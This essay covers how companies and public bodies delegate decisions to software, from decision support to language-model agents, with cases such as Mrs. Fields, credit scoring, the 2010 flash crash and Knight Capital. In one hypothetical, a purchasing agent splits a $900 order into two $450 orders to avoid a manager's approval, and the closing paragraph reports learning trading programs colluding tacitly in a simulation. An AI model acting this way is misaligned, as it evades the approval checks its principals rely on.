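# How large organizations act through machine agents, and who then directs them

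## How an organization acts through machines

Companies and government bodies leave a large and growing share of their decisions to software. Programs reorder stock, trade shares, and choose which posts a person sees online. They also decide how much a company pays for its goods and whether a household qualifies for a benefit. Since 2023, organizations have also begun giving open-ended office work, such as answering correspondence or writing code, to systems built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. People disagree about who ends up in charge. Executives may gain more control over their organization, or the outside company that built the software may gain influence over it. Economists and sociologists developed most of the terms needed to distinguish these outcomes, originally to describe human subordinates.

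A *machine agent* is software that takes or triggers actions on an organization's behalf. The term covers a fixed trading rule as well as a language model with access to email and a company account. The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts, and *delegation* means authorizing the agent to make a class of decisions for the principal. These terms come from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party hands work to another that it cannot fully watch. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the theory to public administration, but have to adjust its assumption that an agent may shirk or pursue private ends. They argue that software has no such intentions, but its output can still differ from what the principal wanted because the training data were skewed or somebody defined the goal badly.

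*Decision support* is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person keeps the right to decide. The same calculation can recommend a decision or make it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1978) said that the calculating tools of postwar management science "have to be capable of actually making or recommending decisions". A formula that prints a suggested order becomes a machine agent when someone connects its output to the ordering system. If a person must approve each output before it takes effect, the arrangement has a *human in the loop*. If that person replaces the output with a different decision, that is an *override*.

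Machine agents differ a great deal in what they can do unasked. A rule-based program carries out only the instructions its author wrote. If the rule is to reorder when stock falls to a certain level, the program will reorder at that level even on the day before the building closes permanently. A learned model gets its rule from past data. Engineers choose the examples and a measure of error, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until the error is small. The model can then return answers for cases nobody foresaw, often without anyone being able to state the rule behind them. The form of the answer is still fixed, so a model that forecasts demand produces a quantity and cannot email the warehouse with a question.

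A *language-model agent* might. It is a machine agent built on a large language model that plans several steps and uses tools such as email, databases or code. Its principal supplies a goal in ordinary language and the agent generates the steps, including steps that nobody listed. Wuttke and colleagues imagine an assistant for housing subsidies that would interpret what an applicant writes, retrieve the relevant data, fill in the forms and submit them. With a rule-based program one can read the rule to find out what it will do. With a language-model agent the firmer guide is the list of tools and permissions, because that is what bounds the steps it can take. (Many real systems are mixtures, for example a language-model agent that consults a learned forecast and sits behind a fixed spending rule.)

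### Obedience and decisions before software

The German sociologist Max Weber asked why staff carry out orders. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defines "imperative control" as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Controlling a large number of people normally takes an administrative staff that whoever is at the top can rely on. Custom, personal attachment and material interest all help secure the staff's obedience, but Weber thought them too weak on their own, so systems of authority also cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. In a modern office, this is a belief in the legitimacy of rules. Staff owe obedience to an impersonal legal order, and to a superior only within the scope of the superior's office. Weber's chapter on the subject, which appears in English as *Bureaucracy* (2019), finds the same elements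 in public authority and in the management of advanced private companies.

Very little of this applies to a conventional program, which needs no salary, habit or belief in legitimacy to execute an instruction. A clerk has grounds to refuse an instruction that exceeds the authority of the superior's office, but a program will execute it unless somebody has written that limit into the software as a permission.

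Herbert Simon was interested in how organizations divide up decisions. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), a critical reading of his book *Administrative Behavior*, quotes his view that a useful description of an organization states which decisions each person makes and under what influences. Executives influence the people below them through formal authority (backed by the power to hire and fire), loyalty and training. Simon held that hardly any decision belongs to one individual. Even when one person bears final responsibility for a decision, its components can be traced through formal and informal channels to many others.

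The same reading criticizes Simon for assuming that these components fit together sensibly, when real organizations suffer from conflicts of interest and poor communication between divisions. The criticism has some merit where machines are involved, because a program takes over some components of a decision and leaves the rest to people, who may not know which ones are still theirs.

### Formal and real authority

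*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) is the standard account of how the right to decide can be separated from control. It calls the recognized right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. For example, shareholders have formal powers over a board of directors but limited control of it, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. The separation arises from differences in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but usually won't if the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly the same thing.

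Take a manager whose signature every purchase requires, and a system that proposes 200 purchases each morning. If she gives them an hour, she has 18 seconds for each. She signs whatever the system proposes. This looks like negligence, and it may be, but Aghion and Tirole's model shows why it can also be the sensible course. Let *B* be the value to her of the best available purchase, *E* the probability that she works out for herself which purchase that is, and *e* the probability that the system finds something to propose. Let *α* be the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the system's proposal. Her expected payoff is then

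*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − the cost of her own checking.

The first term covers purchases she understands and decides herself. The second covers those she does not understand but signs anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.8. She decides 20 percent of the cases herself and signs 72 percent on trust. In the other 8 percent, neither she nor the system has enough information to choose, so no purchase happens. Leaving aside the effort of checking, she can expect 0.776*B* per case. She signs because she could expect only 0.2*B* if she refused to sign anything she had not worked out herself. She keeps her formal authority, but real authority over 72 percent of the cases has passed to the people who determine what the system proposes.

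A better system also gives her less reason to check. In the model, the gain from a little more checking is proportional to (1 − *αe*)*B*. This is 0.28*B* with these numbers, but would be 0.6*B* if the system found a proposal only half the time.

The result depends on the proposals being, on average, better than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that when some proposals could do real damage, even an uninformed superior can use her formal authority by withholding her signature until she gets verifiable information that rules out the damaging ones. They also list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency. A machine agent tends to create both, since it can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them.

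The wording of a proposal also matters. A forecast is one input to a decision that someone still has to make. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, observes that a language model instead recommends an action and gives a plausible rationale for it. Park argues that a system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers still give final approval.

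Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, objected that theories built solely on agency, asymmetric information and similar ideas ignore authority, identification and coordination. A buyer who identifies with the hospital she works for may question a foolish order even though nobody rewards her for it. Replacing her with a program removes that check, and the payoff formula above does not include that loss.

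### Four questions

"Who is in charge?" is therefore too coarse a question to ask about a machine agent. Four narrower ones do better:

1. Who sets the *objective*, the goal or measured quantity that the agent pursues?
2. Who sets the *operating limits*, the caps and permissions that bound what it may do, such as a spending ceiling?
3. Who makes the *case decision*, the decision about one person, order, post or seller, as opposed to the rule behind it?
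4. Who can stop or reverse it?

The fourth, the power to reverse a decision, is worth less than it seems. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal may step in afterwards at a cost. If undoing an order costs $300 in fees and staff time, a sensible manager will correct only the mistakes that cost more than that, and the smaller ones will stand, however many there are. Taking back the whole class of decisions is even harder. Once an office has let go of the staff who used to do the work, it can no longer easily withdraw the task from the machine, a problem Wuttke and colleagues call dependency.

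### One purchase order, handled three ways

A hospital ward runs low on examination gloves. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026), a position paper about manufacturing companies, breaks an organization's action into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with optional controls after the decision and after the execution. The low stock is the trigger in all three versions of this example.

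A hospital clerk picks a seller from the approved list and sends an order for 60 boxes at $7 each. The head of purchasing has set the objective, which is never to run out and to pay as little as possible. The finance director has set the limits. The clerk may spend up to $500 per order, and the department head must approve anything larger and can block it. The clerk makes the case decision and can hold back any order, even for a reason no written rule covers, such as a nurse mentioning that the ward is closing next month.

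An analyst in the purchasing office writes a program that orders 60 boxes from the cheapest approved seller whenever stock falls below 30. Officially, the head of purchasing still sets the objective, but the analyst turned "never run out" into the number 30, and a different number would strike a different balance between shortages and storage costs. The spending ceiling is now a setting that anyone with administrator rights can edit. No one decides anything on the day of an order, because the analyst made the case decision for every order months earlier. Stopping an order takes someone who knows about the ward and can also log in to the system, and there may be no such person. If the hospital later replaces the fixed threshold with a learned forecast of demand, the analyst chooses the data and the measure of error instead of the number, and the orders follow from those.

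The head of purchasing tells a language-model agent, in one sentence, to keep the ward in gloves and spend less than last year. The agent has access to the stock database, the purchasing mailbox and the ordering system. It may ask five sellers for quotes, find a cheaper glove in another material, and order that. It may learn of the ward closure from an email thread and order nothing, which the program could not have done. A single $900 order would have to wait for the department head, but the agent may instead place two $450 orders on consecutive days, which a limit of $500 per order does not forbid.

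Here the four answers spread out furthest. The objective is the sentence from the head of purchasing, as interpreted by a model that an outside company trained. That company is the *supplier*, the firm that builds, hosts or updates the machine agent. Park distinguishes three levels of control over a commercial model: the supplier shapes it in training, the organization writes its prompts and workflows, and the users put questions to it and apply their own judgement. The hospital can act on the second and third levels and cannot loosen what the supplier fixed at the first. Park's name for this is "stacked delegation", since the hospital delegates to a system whose own boundaries someone else governs. (A hospital that controlled the training of a model on its own servers would be in a different position, which Park leaves out of the analysis.)

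The finance director, the IT administrator who granted the agent access, and the agent's supplier set its operating limits. No person chooses the glove material, although if the order is large enough to need a signature, the person who signs has formally made the choice. The administrator can cut off the agent's access in a minute, but the seller may have shipped the gloves by then. One update by the supplier can change how the agent behaves in every hospital that uses it.

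Marx and colleagues would probably not object to giving the glove order to a machine. They decide who should hold a task by whether it is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how narrow the range of solutions is. The glove order suits a machine on all of these criteria. Choosing a site for a new factory does not, and they expect people to keep a part in that decision. The criteria help an organization decide whether to delegate a task, but it can satisfy all of them and still not know who chose the number 30.

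### What an organization chart leaves out

The three versions are identical on the hospital's organization chart, which has a box for purchasing, a box for finance and a line from each department head to the director. The chart records formal authority over people and omits the analyst's threshold, the administrator's access rights and the supplier's updates. Nobody has to intend this split between formal authority and control of the system. Objectives come out of planning, limits out of budgeting and software configuration, and case decisions out of the daily running of the system, so different people with different skills supply them at different times.

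Organization charts omit software, but they were poor guides to how organizations act even before there was any. Gibbons (2003), in *How Organizations Behave*, quotes the sociologists Peter Blau and Richard Scott, who wrote in 1962 that nobody can understand a formal organization without also studying its informal relations and unofficial norms. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, gives a hypothetical example. Company policy requires a regional director to approve any price discount above ten percent. The company has just promoted someone to the post, but the sales staff still take hard cases to her predecessor, and the permissions in the pricing software are still in the predecessor's name. Human colleagues work around the mismatch without much thought, but a machine agent that takes its permissions from the pricing software would refuse the new director's approval.

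Shariff, an independent researcher who has yet to test the framework, also argues that machine agents shift the main source of leverage to whoever controls their objectives and permissions. The glove order supports this for the analyst and the administrator. The claim fits less well for people who can stop the agent, since a director who can cancel the supplier's contract has leverage without changing any settings. Formal reporting lines also retain some authority, because the head of purchasing can order the analyst to change the 30 to a 50, provided she knows the number is there.

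## Head offices take decisions from branches, 1958 to the 2000s

The analyst who chose the number 30 decided when one hospital ward would reorder gloves. A chain with 500 branches can set the same kind of number for every branch at once, and whoever sets it makes a decision that 500 local managers used to make. Moving decisions from local staff or units to the top of an organization is called *centralization*. The management scholars Leavitt and Whisler (1958) predicted in *Management in the 1980s*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, that computers, together with the new mathematical methods of management science, would recentralize large companies and thin out their middle management.

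The reasoning starts from the work of middle managers, who gathered reports from plants and shops, condensed them for their superiors, and turned broad plans into orders for a particular week and place. Much of this work is information processing. If a computer can deliver the figures to head office, and a formula can turn them into a plan, the company needs fewer middle managers and has less reason to leave the planning to them. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) give a recent version of the premise in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*. They argue that chief executives used to delegate because the information they needed was scattered among many people and one human brain can process only so much of it.

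In 1978, the aircraft maker Lockheed-Georgia began developing an early system for the reporting half of this work. Its president wanted concise, timely information for his top executives. Power (2002), in *Gaining Competitive Advantage with DSS*, lists cheaper reports and presentations among the intended benefits. The system informed executives but left decisions to them.

### A day at Mrs. Fields

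Debbi Fields opened her first cookie shop in Palo Alto, California, in 1977. Ten years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields* (1987) reported that the chain had more than 500 stores, from Britain to Australia, and had made $87 million in sales the previous year. Her husband Randy, who had studied statistics and artificial intelligence, designed the chain's software with a colleague and began installing it in the stores around 1985. He told Power (2004), in the interview *Randy Fields*, that he had wanted to put his wife into "a human Xerox machine" and place a copy in every shop.

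The store manager began the day by entering its type, such as a Saturday, Thanksgiving or the day of the Super Bowl. *Product demand system and method* (Fields, Quinn and Tondevold, 1994), a patent the company first applied for in 1989, describes how the program then planned production. Its database held a curve of past demand for each day type and a record of the shop's equipment, down to the number of ovens and mixers. The program used these to estimate demand for each product in each quarter of an hour, and the screen displayed how much to prepare and when. The manager also got a sales goal for every hour.

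As the day went on, the staff entered actual sales and the program revised its estimates, weighting the recent trend by a measure of confidence in it. If by 11 o'clock a shop had sold 40 percent more than estimated, a weight of one quarter would raise the next estimates by 10 percent. Fields and his co-inventors thought the simplest correction, raising every remaining estimate by the full 40 percent, was unreliable because a single busload of tourists could have caused the whole surge.

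The software also generated orders for supplies, scheduled crews and helped select job applicants for interview. Managers had previously judged for themselves how much dough to mix, when to bake it, how many people to call in and what to reorder. Now they mainly entered a description of the day, and a program that head office had written produced the answers.

It is less clear whether the manager could still disagree. Randy Fields called the program's output "suggestions" and said the point was to free managers from paperwork so they could look after customers and the product. His wife, Debbi, insisted in the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe* that the business still "requires a lot of day-to-day management". So the manager kept formal authority over each batch. But the hourly goals came from the same software, and head office could see who missed them. The reporter who followed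 Debbi Fields in 1987 heard her tell an employee by phone that one of his stores was 56 percent down and that he had to find out why. Managers therefore had a good reason to follow the screen. Those who ignored it presumably had little to fear from such a call if they sold plenty of cookies, but if they fell short, they would have had to explain the override as well as the result.

Managers also had less room for judgement over time. At first the program prompted the manager for input whenever something unusual happened. According to Power, the company eventually programmed the system to respond to many of these exceptions automatically. The patent claims a version in which the schedule controls the production equipment directly, which would turn the store's decision support into a machine agent.

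According to a company history that Power reproduces, the software cut the paperwork of district and regional managers by 60 to 70 percent. By 2004 Randy Fields was selling such software to other retailers and said, much more bluntly than before, that "the objective isn't to support managers, but to eliminate them." He expected machines to take over the routine decisions of district managers, who would become coaches and auditors responsible for many more stores each. His prediction nearly matches the 1958 forecast, though he had a commercial interest in making it.

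Mrs. Fields' lenders took nearly 80 percent of the company in 1993, and the Los Angeles Times' *Creditors Put Bite on Mrs. Fields Cookies* (1993) attributed this to heavy debt and falling sales. The takeover is little evidence for or against the software. The company later used the software with franchisees, who run their own outlets, and the business magazine *Success* reported that sales had risen 17 percent in the franchised outlets using it. Without a comparison with the other outlets, it is hard to know how much of the rise the software caused. With the software, head office could track the number of muffins per hour even in shops that franchisees ran.

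### Stock, staff and loans

A cookie lasts about two hours, so a cookie shop has to revise its plan throughout the day. A general store can recalculate less often. Suppose it sells 20 bottles of shampoo a day, deliveries take three days, and head office wants a reserve of 15 bottles. The store needs 75 bottles on the shelf or in transit. If it has 40 on the shelf and 10 in transit, a replenishment program orders 25 more.

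A store employee can do this sum for one product in a few seconds. A program at head office can do it for every product in every store each night, and can also learn from other branches' sales. The local manager no longer decides how much to order, and therefore how much risk of an empty shelf to accept. As with the closing hospital ward, the manager's knowledge of a festival on Saturday affects the order only if it reaches the software.

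Walmart is the usual example of a retailer that built its strength on such information, and Brynjolfsson and Benzell call it an exemplar in monitoring logistics and consumer demand. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) build a formal model of how AI could centralize control. They imagine a shopkeeper who knows which customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, and argue that software analyzing detailed sales data at Walmart's headquarters can now reverse the advantage of such local knowledge.

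When the local party loses its advantage, it loses more than a say in the order. Brynjolfsson and Benzell model a wholesaler and a retailer. The wholesaler puts effort *W* into the product, and the retailer puts effort *R* into understanding local customers. Revenue is √(*W·R*), and each side's cost is half the square of its effort. While each side has information that the other needs, they split the revenue equally. Each bears the full cost of extra effort but gets half the gain, so both hold back and choose an effort of 1/4. Revenue is then 1/4, and each is left with 3/32 after the cost of effort.

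If the wholesaler learns everything the retailer knows, it no longer has to share revenue. It can instead specify the retailer's effort in a contract and pay just enough to cover the cost of that effort. Both efforts rise to 1/2 and revenue doubles to 1/2. Their joint surplus rises from 3/16 to 1/4, but all of it goes to the wholesaler. The retailer still receives 1/8, but for twice the effort, and has nothing left after covering its cost.

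The model leaves out a lot, including any rival wholesaler who might offer the retailer a better deal. But it helps separate efficiency from bargaining power, because the same change raises efficiency and destroys the retailer's bargaining power. A salaried store manager is in a similar position if the company had to pay her well mainly because she knew the customers.

Centralization can also happen when a chain replaces independent shops, without any manager losing the power to decide. Brynjolfsson and Benzell retell the case of Independence, Iowa, where Walmart sold $10 million of goods in 1985, its first full year in town. Total retail sales there rose by only $2.1 million, which implies that the other shops lost nearly $8 million in sales. About a dozen local businesses, whose owners had each decided what to stock, closed over the next four years. It is hard to say how much of this was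 due to information systems, because a large discount store would have hurt small shops with or without them.

Staffing also moved to formulas, where the choice of objective mattered most. The catalogue retailer L.L. Bean had run its telephone sales by a service standard, such as 14 calls per agent per hour. In 1989 it built a model that kept adding phone lines and agents until another one would cost more than it brought in. The model needed a price for keeping a caller waiting and for losing an order for good, so whoever set those prices had a large say in how long customers waited. The company estimated that a $40,000 investment raised profit by more than $9 million in the first year, though nobody outside the company seems to have checked that figure.

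In bank lending, a formula replaced the loan officer's judgment on individual applications. A loan officer used to interview the applicant, perhaps telephone an employer, and then decide. With credit scoring, a statistician compares past borrowers who repaid with those who did not, and assigns points to the characteristics that distinguish them, such as income, time in the current job and earlier missed payments. Managers at head office choose a cutoff. If the cutoff is 600 and an applicant scores 590, the bank rejects the application, even if the officer knows that the applicant starts a better job on Monday. The officer still enters the data and tells the applicant the result.

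The shop manager could at least bake another tray. A loan officer bound by the score cannot lend at all without someone else's permission, and a bank that does permit overrides can count them and compare how those loans turn out. Head office also gains a control it never had over a few hundred separate judgements, because raising the cutoff by ten points tightens lending at every branch the next morning. There is something to be said for this from the applicant's side. A formula gives the same answer to two people with the same data, which a tired or prejudiced officer may not. (The weights can carry over prejudice from the bank's past lending, though, and a customer can't argue with them across a desk.)

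### Was the forecast right?

Leavitt and Whisler had opponents almost at once. *IT in the 1990s*, a later review of computing and management, lists a 1961 article by J. F. Burlingame, *Information Technology and Decentralization*, as opposing their view. By 1970, Zannetos and Sertel's *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* described "a full spectrum of arguments" in the literature. For more than two decades, researchers published little evidence that the forecast was coming true. When they began to count middle managers, some found that computers reduced their number and others that computers increased it.

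Counting managers may have been the wrong test. The Butler Cox Foundation's *The Impact of Information Technology on Corporate Organisation Structure* (1987) observed that redundancies are the obvious effect of a new system, while changes in jobs, reporting lines and management roles are easier to overlook. A count would have missed any change in the Mrs. Fields store manager's role, for example, because she kept her job and her title.

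Computers can also be expected to have mixed results because they reduce the drawbacks of both central and local decision-making. A company that decides everything at the top spends money moving information upward, and often decides late or badly because some of it never arrives. If it lets branches decide, local staff may pursue aims of their own. Cheaper communication favors centralization, since a branch can send its question to head office and get an answer in time. But a computer that gives a local employee the relevant facts makes it safer to let that employee decide, particularly if head office can check the results afterwards.

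The snack maker Frito-Lay did the second of these deliberately. In the late 1980s its managers wanted delivery drivers to decide on promotions and product mix for their own customers. The company gave 10,000 drivers hand-held computers that recorded every sale to every customer, and the data went to headquarters in Texas. Power describes the result as decentralized decision-making with centralized control, because drivers made the decisions about individual customers while headquarters gained the ability to monitor them. However, Power's cases are business-school classics, which rarely include companies whose systems failed.

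There is better evidence on predictive analytics, software that uses past data to forecast such things as demand or machine breakdowns. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* (2019), by the accounting scholars Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian, used confidential US Census Bureau records on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants to compare 2010 with 2015. It found that use of these tools had grown markedly, above all in younger plants and stable industries. Plants that made more use of them delegated less to local managers. The three later found that such plants also had lower managerial payrolls and tied workers' bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to measured performance.

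Both main points of the 1958 forecast, then, fit American factories half a century later. The study can't show whether the software caused the centralization, since a company that already wants to run its plants from the center has more reason to buy forecasting software. The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a summary from Labro and Lang's university, adds that the plants became more efficient, so the shift may well have paid for itself. Headquarters also tended to decide which data the plants should gather. A plant manager who knows that one machine runs badly in humid weather can get that into the forecast only if headquarters has asked for humidity data.

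## Trading programs, 1987 to now

A plant manager who distrusts a forecast usually has a few days to object. Traders have less time, and in the fastest markets it has shrunk since the 1980s to millionths of a second. Trading firms therefore handed individual decisions to programs more completely than shops or factories did, and tried to keep control by setting limits in advance.

### Portfolio insurance

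In the 1980s many American pension funds adopted *portfolio insurance*, a formula for selling shares as prices fell so that the fund's value would stay above a chosen floor. In one simple version, the fund holds shares worth five times its cushion, the amount by which its value exceeds the floor. A fund worth $100 million with a floor of $90 million has a cushion of $10 million, so it holds $50 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10 percent, its shares are worth $45 million and the whole fund is worth $95 million. The cushion is now $5 million, so the fund may hold only $25 million in shares and must sell $20 million.

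This works for one fund, as long as it can find buyers near the current price. But if funds worth $60 billion all follow the rule, the same fall produces $12 billion of sell orders, which push prices down and trigger more selling. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent, its largest one-day percentage fall. A presidential task force found that mechanical selling by portfolio insurers had fed the decline. Economists still dispute how much this selling mattered, because share prices also fell steeply in countries where few funds used the technique.

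A fund's trustees set its minimum value, its advisers chose the formula, and a computer worked out how much to sell. In 1987 a person usually still placed the order and could have held it back, but waiting was risky because the fund would fall below its minimum if prices kept falling.

### Splitting orders and quoting prices

An investor who offers a very large block of shares at once will drive the price down before selling most of it. An *execution algorithm* cuts the order into small pieces and feeds them into the market over time. Investors often set it to supply a fixed percentage of all trading, on the theory that a busy market can absorb more. A person still chooses what to sell and how much, and the program times each sale.

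Market making leaves people even less to decide. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same thing all day and earns the difference between its two prices. Suppose a firm's program bids $100.00 for a share and offers to sell at $100.02. Buying and then selling 1,000 shares earns $20. But if news lifts the share's value to $100.10 and a faster rival buys 1,000 shares at the old offer, the firm loses $80. To avoid this loss, the program must cancel the old offer before the rival's order arrives, and it may have only microseconds to do so. A person takes about a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds, to react, so no one at the firm can decide whether to cancel a particular offer. People can choose the model, the largest position the program may hold, and the loss at which it must stop.

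The evidence for this race is good. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade over four days of May 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. More than 15,000 accounts traded, and 16 of them, which the researchers called High Frequency Traders, accounted for about a third of the volume. On the three days before the crash, these accounts made 34 percent of purchases that took up an existing offer. Their share was 58 percent for the last 100 contracts sold at the old price just before the price rose. They were reaching old offers before the slower traders could withdraw them.

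### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time that day, an investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It does not name the seller, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was the fund company Waddell & Reed. According to a passage of the report quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, the seller used an algorithm set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "but without regard to price or time".

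The time such an order takes depends on how busy the market is:

time = 75,000 ÷ (0.09 × contracts traded per minute).

The program sells 9 percent of the market's trading volume. If the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900 of them and finishes in about 83 minutes. At 50,000 a minute, it sells 4,500 and finishes in about 17. Panic raises trading volume, so the program sells fastest when buyers are most frightened. On the three previous days, the market had averaged about 5,920 contracts a minute, and at that pace the order would have taken about 2 hours and 20 minutes. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes. If it kept to 9 percent, the market was trading around 30,000 contracts a minute, about five times the average of the previous three days.

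Volume is also a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Suppose fast traders pass the same 100 contracts among themselves ten times. That adds 1,000 contracts to the volume, so the program sells another 90 in the next minute, although no lasting buyer has appeared. A minimum price or a minimum time for completing the sale would have broken this loop.

The fast traders bought at first but limited how much they held. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly a twentieth of the order. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the worst moment, the fast accounts sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell much further. Other traders bought most of the contracts being sold. Many of them were probably buying cheap futures while selling the corresponding shares, which would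 have carried the fall into the stock market.

By 2:45:28 p.m. the standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still submit and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

Prices of many individual shares were still disrupted. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier levels. The Dow lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, according to a separate study also called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). No economic or company news could explain the pattern.

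Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how the fast traders' holdings moved with prices as the market fell. The pattern did change for the slower market makers. The fast programs apparently kept to their ordinary limits on holdings, which protected each firm but left the firms together unable to absorb a sale of this size.

The seller's share of the blame is less certain. The market was already under stress over European government debt, and Waddell & Reed said it had not meant to disrupt trading, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The data company Nanex argued that the algorithm never placed orders that would execute immediately against existing bids, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists who studied the seller's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. They also suggested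 that the usual link between the price of the futures and that of a fund tracking the same shares may have broken down. Waddell & Reed had chosen the objective and the 9 percent target, but nobody decided on the individual sales, and the exchange's pause that halted the fall was also automatic.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In the 2010 crash the selling program followed its instructions. Two years later Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about 10 percent of all trading in American-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through orders nobody had meant to send. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

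Knight's order router, called SMARS, received a "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. An old function, Power Peg, had once done this too, using a counter to detect when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

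In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. A flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, switched the new function on. Knight reused the flag that had formerly activated Power Peg, old code it intended to delete at the same time. A technician installed the new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed.

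From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass that information to the router.

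Knight received 212 small orders and made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over those 45 minutes, and at that pace an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about one second. Instead, Knight relied on a person watching a screen that lagged in heavy trading, gave no automatic warnings, and did not display the limits. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies.

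Technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency, and the SEC concluded that its technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight was technically able to stop the router at any point that morning, but that would also have stopped legitimate customers' orders before anyone understood what was wrong.

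### Limits in place of individual decisions

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and the rule already applied to Knight at the time of its losses. It requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. A broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

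A firm might allow no order above $1 million, no price more than 5 percent from the last trade, and no more than $50 million in total across its open orders and positions. Software checks every order and rejects any that would break one of these limits. A person sets the three limits in advance, and they apply to millions of orders that come too fast for anyone to inspect. The limit on the total matters most, and one like it would have caught the hospital agent's second $450 glove order.

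Since 2018 the European Union has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any trading venue. This lets people stop a program before they understand the fault, which Knight's technicians had no way to do. But if Knight had used a kill function after 20 minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares, because cancelling orders does not undo completed trades.

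Such a rule also depends on somebody checking that the limits work. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient, without considering that the router might malfunction. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. He should have certified that the controls did comply, but he did not notice the difference. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

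Wrong data can also go undetected. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks ran a weekend test and then mistakenly used the test data to quote prices when trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. An order based on wrong data can be normal in size and price. The CFTC's 2013 consultation on futures trading, *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, therefore included checks on whether incoming data are reasonable.

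The larger gap is that a firm's limits cover only that firm. Waddell & Reed meant to sell 75,000 contracts and owned the shares it was protecting, so a check for accidental orders or excessive credit would probably not have stopped the sale. In the portfolio insurance example, too, each fund's sale was reasonable by itself. Regulators addressed this across the whole market. Within weeks of the 2010 crash, the SEC was working with exchanges to pause trading automatically in any share whose price moved too far. The pauses give other investors time to decide whether to buy at the new price, though they don't prevent bad orders.

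Meanwhile, trading became even more automated. CFTC staff (2019) compared two periods up to 2018 and found that the automated share of trading fell in only one of the futures contracts they studied.

### Programs that learn to trade less

The programs described so far followed rules that people had written, but a learning program can arrive at a strategy that nobody at the firm chose. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several such programs had private information about an asset's value. The programs earned more than competition should have allowed, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude.

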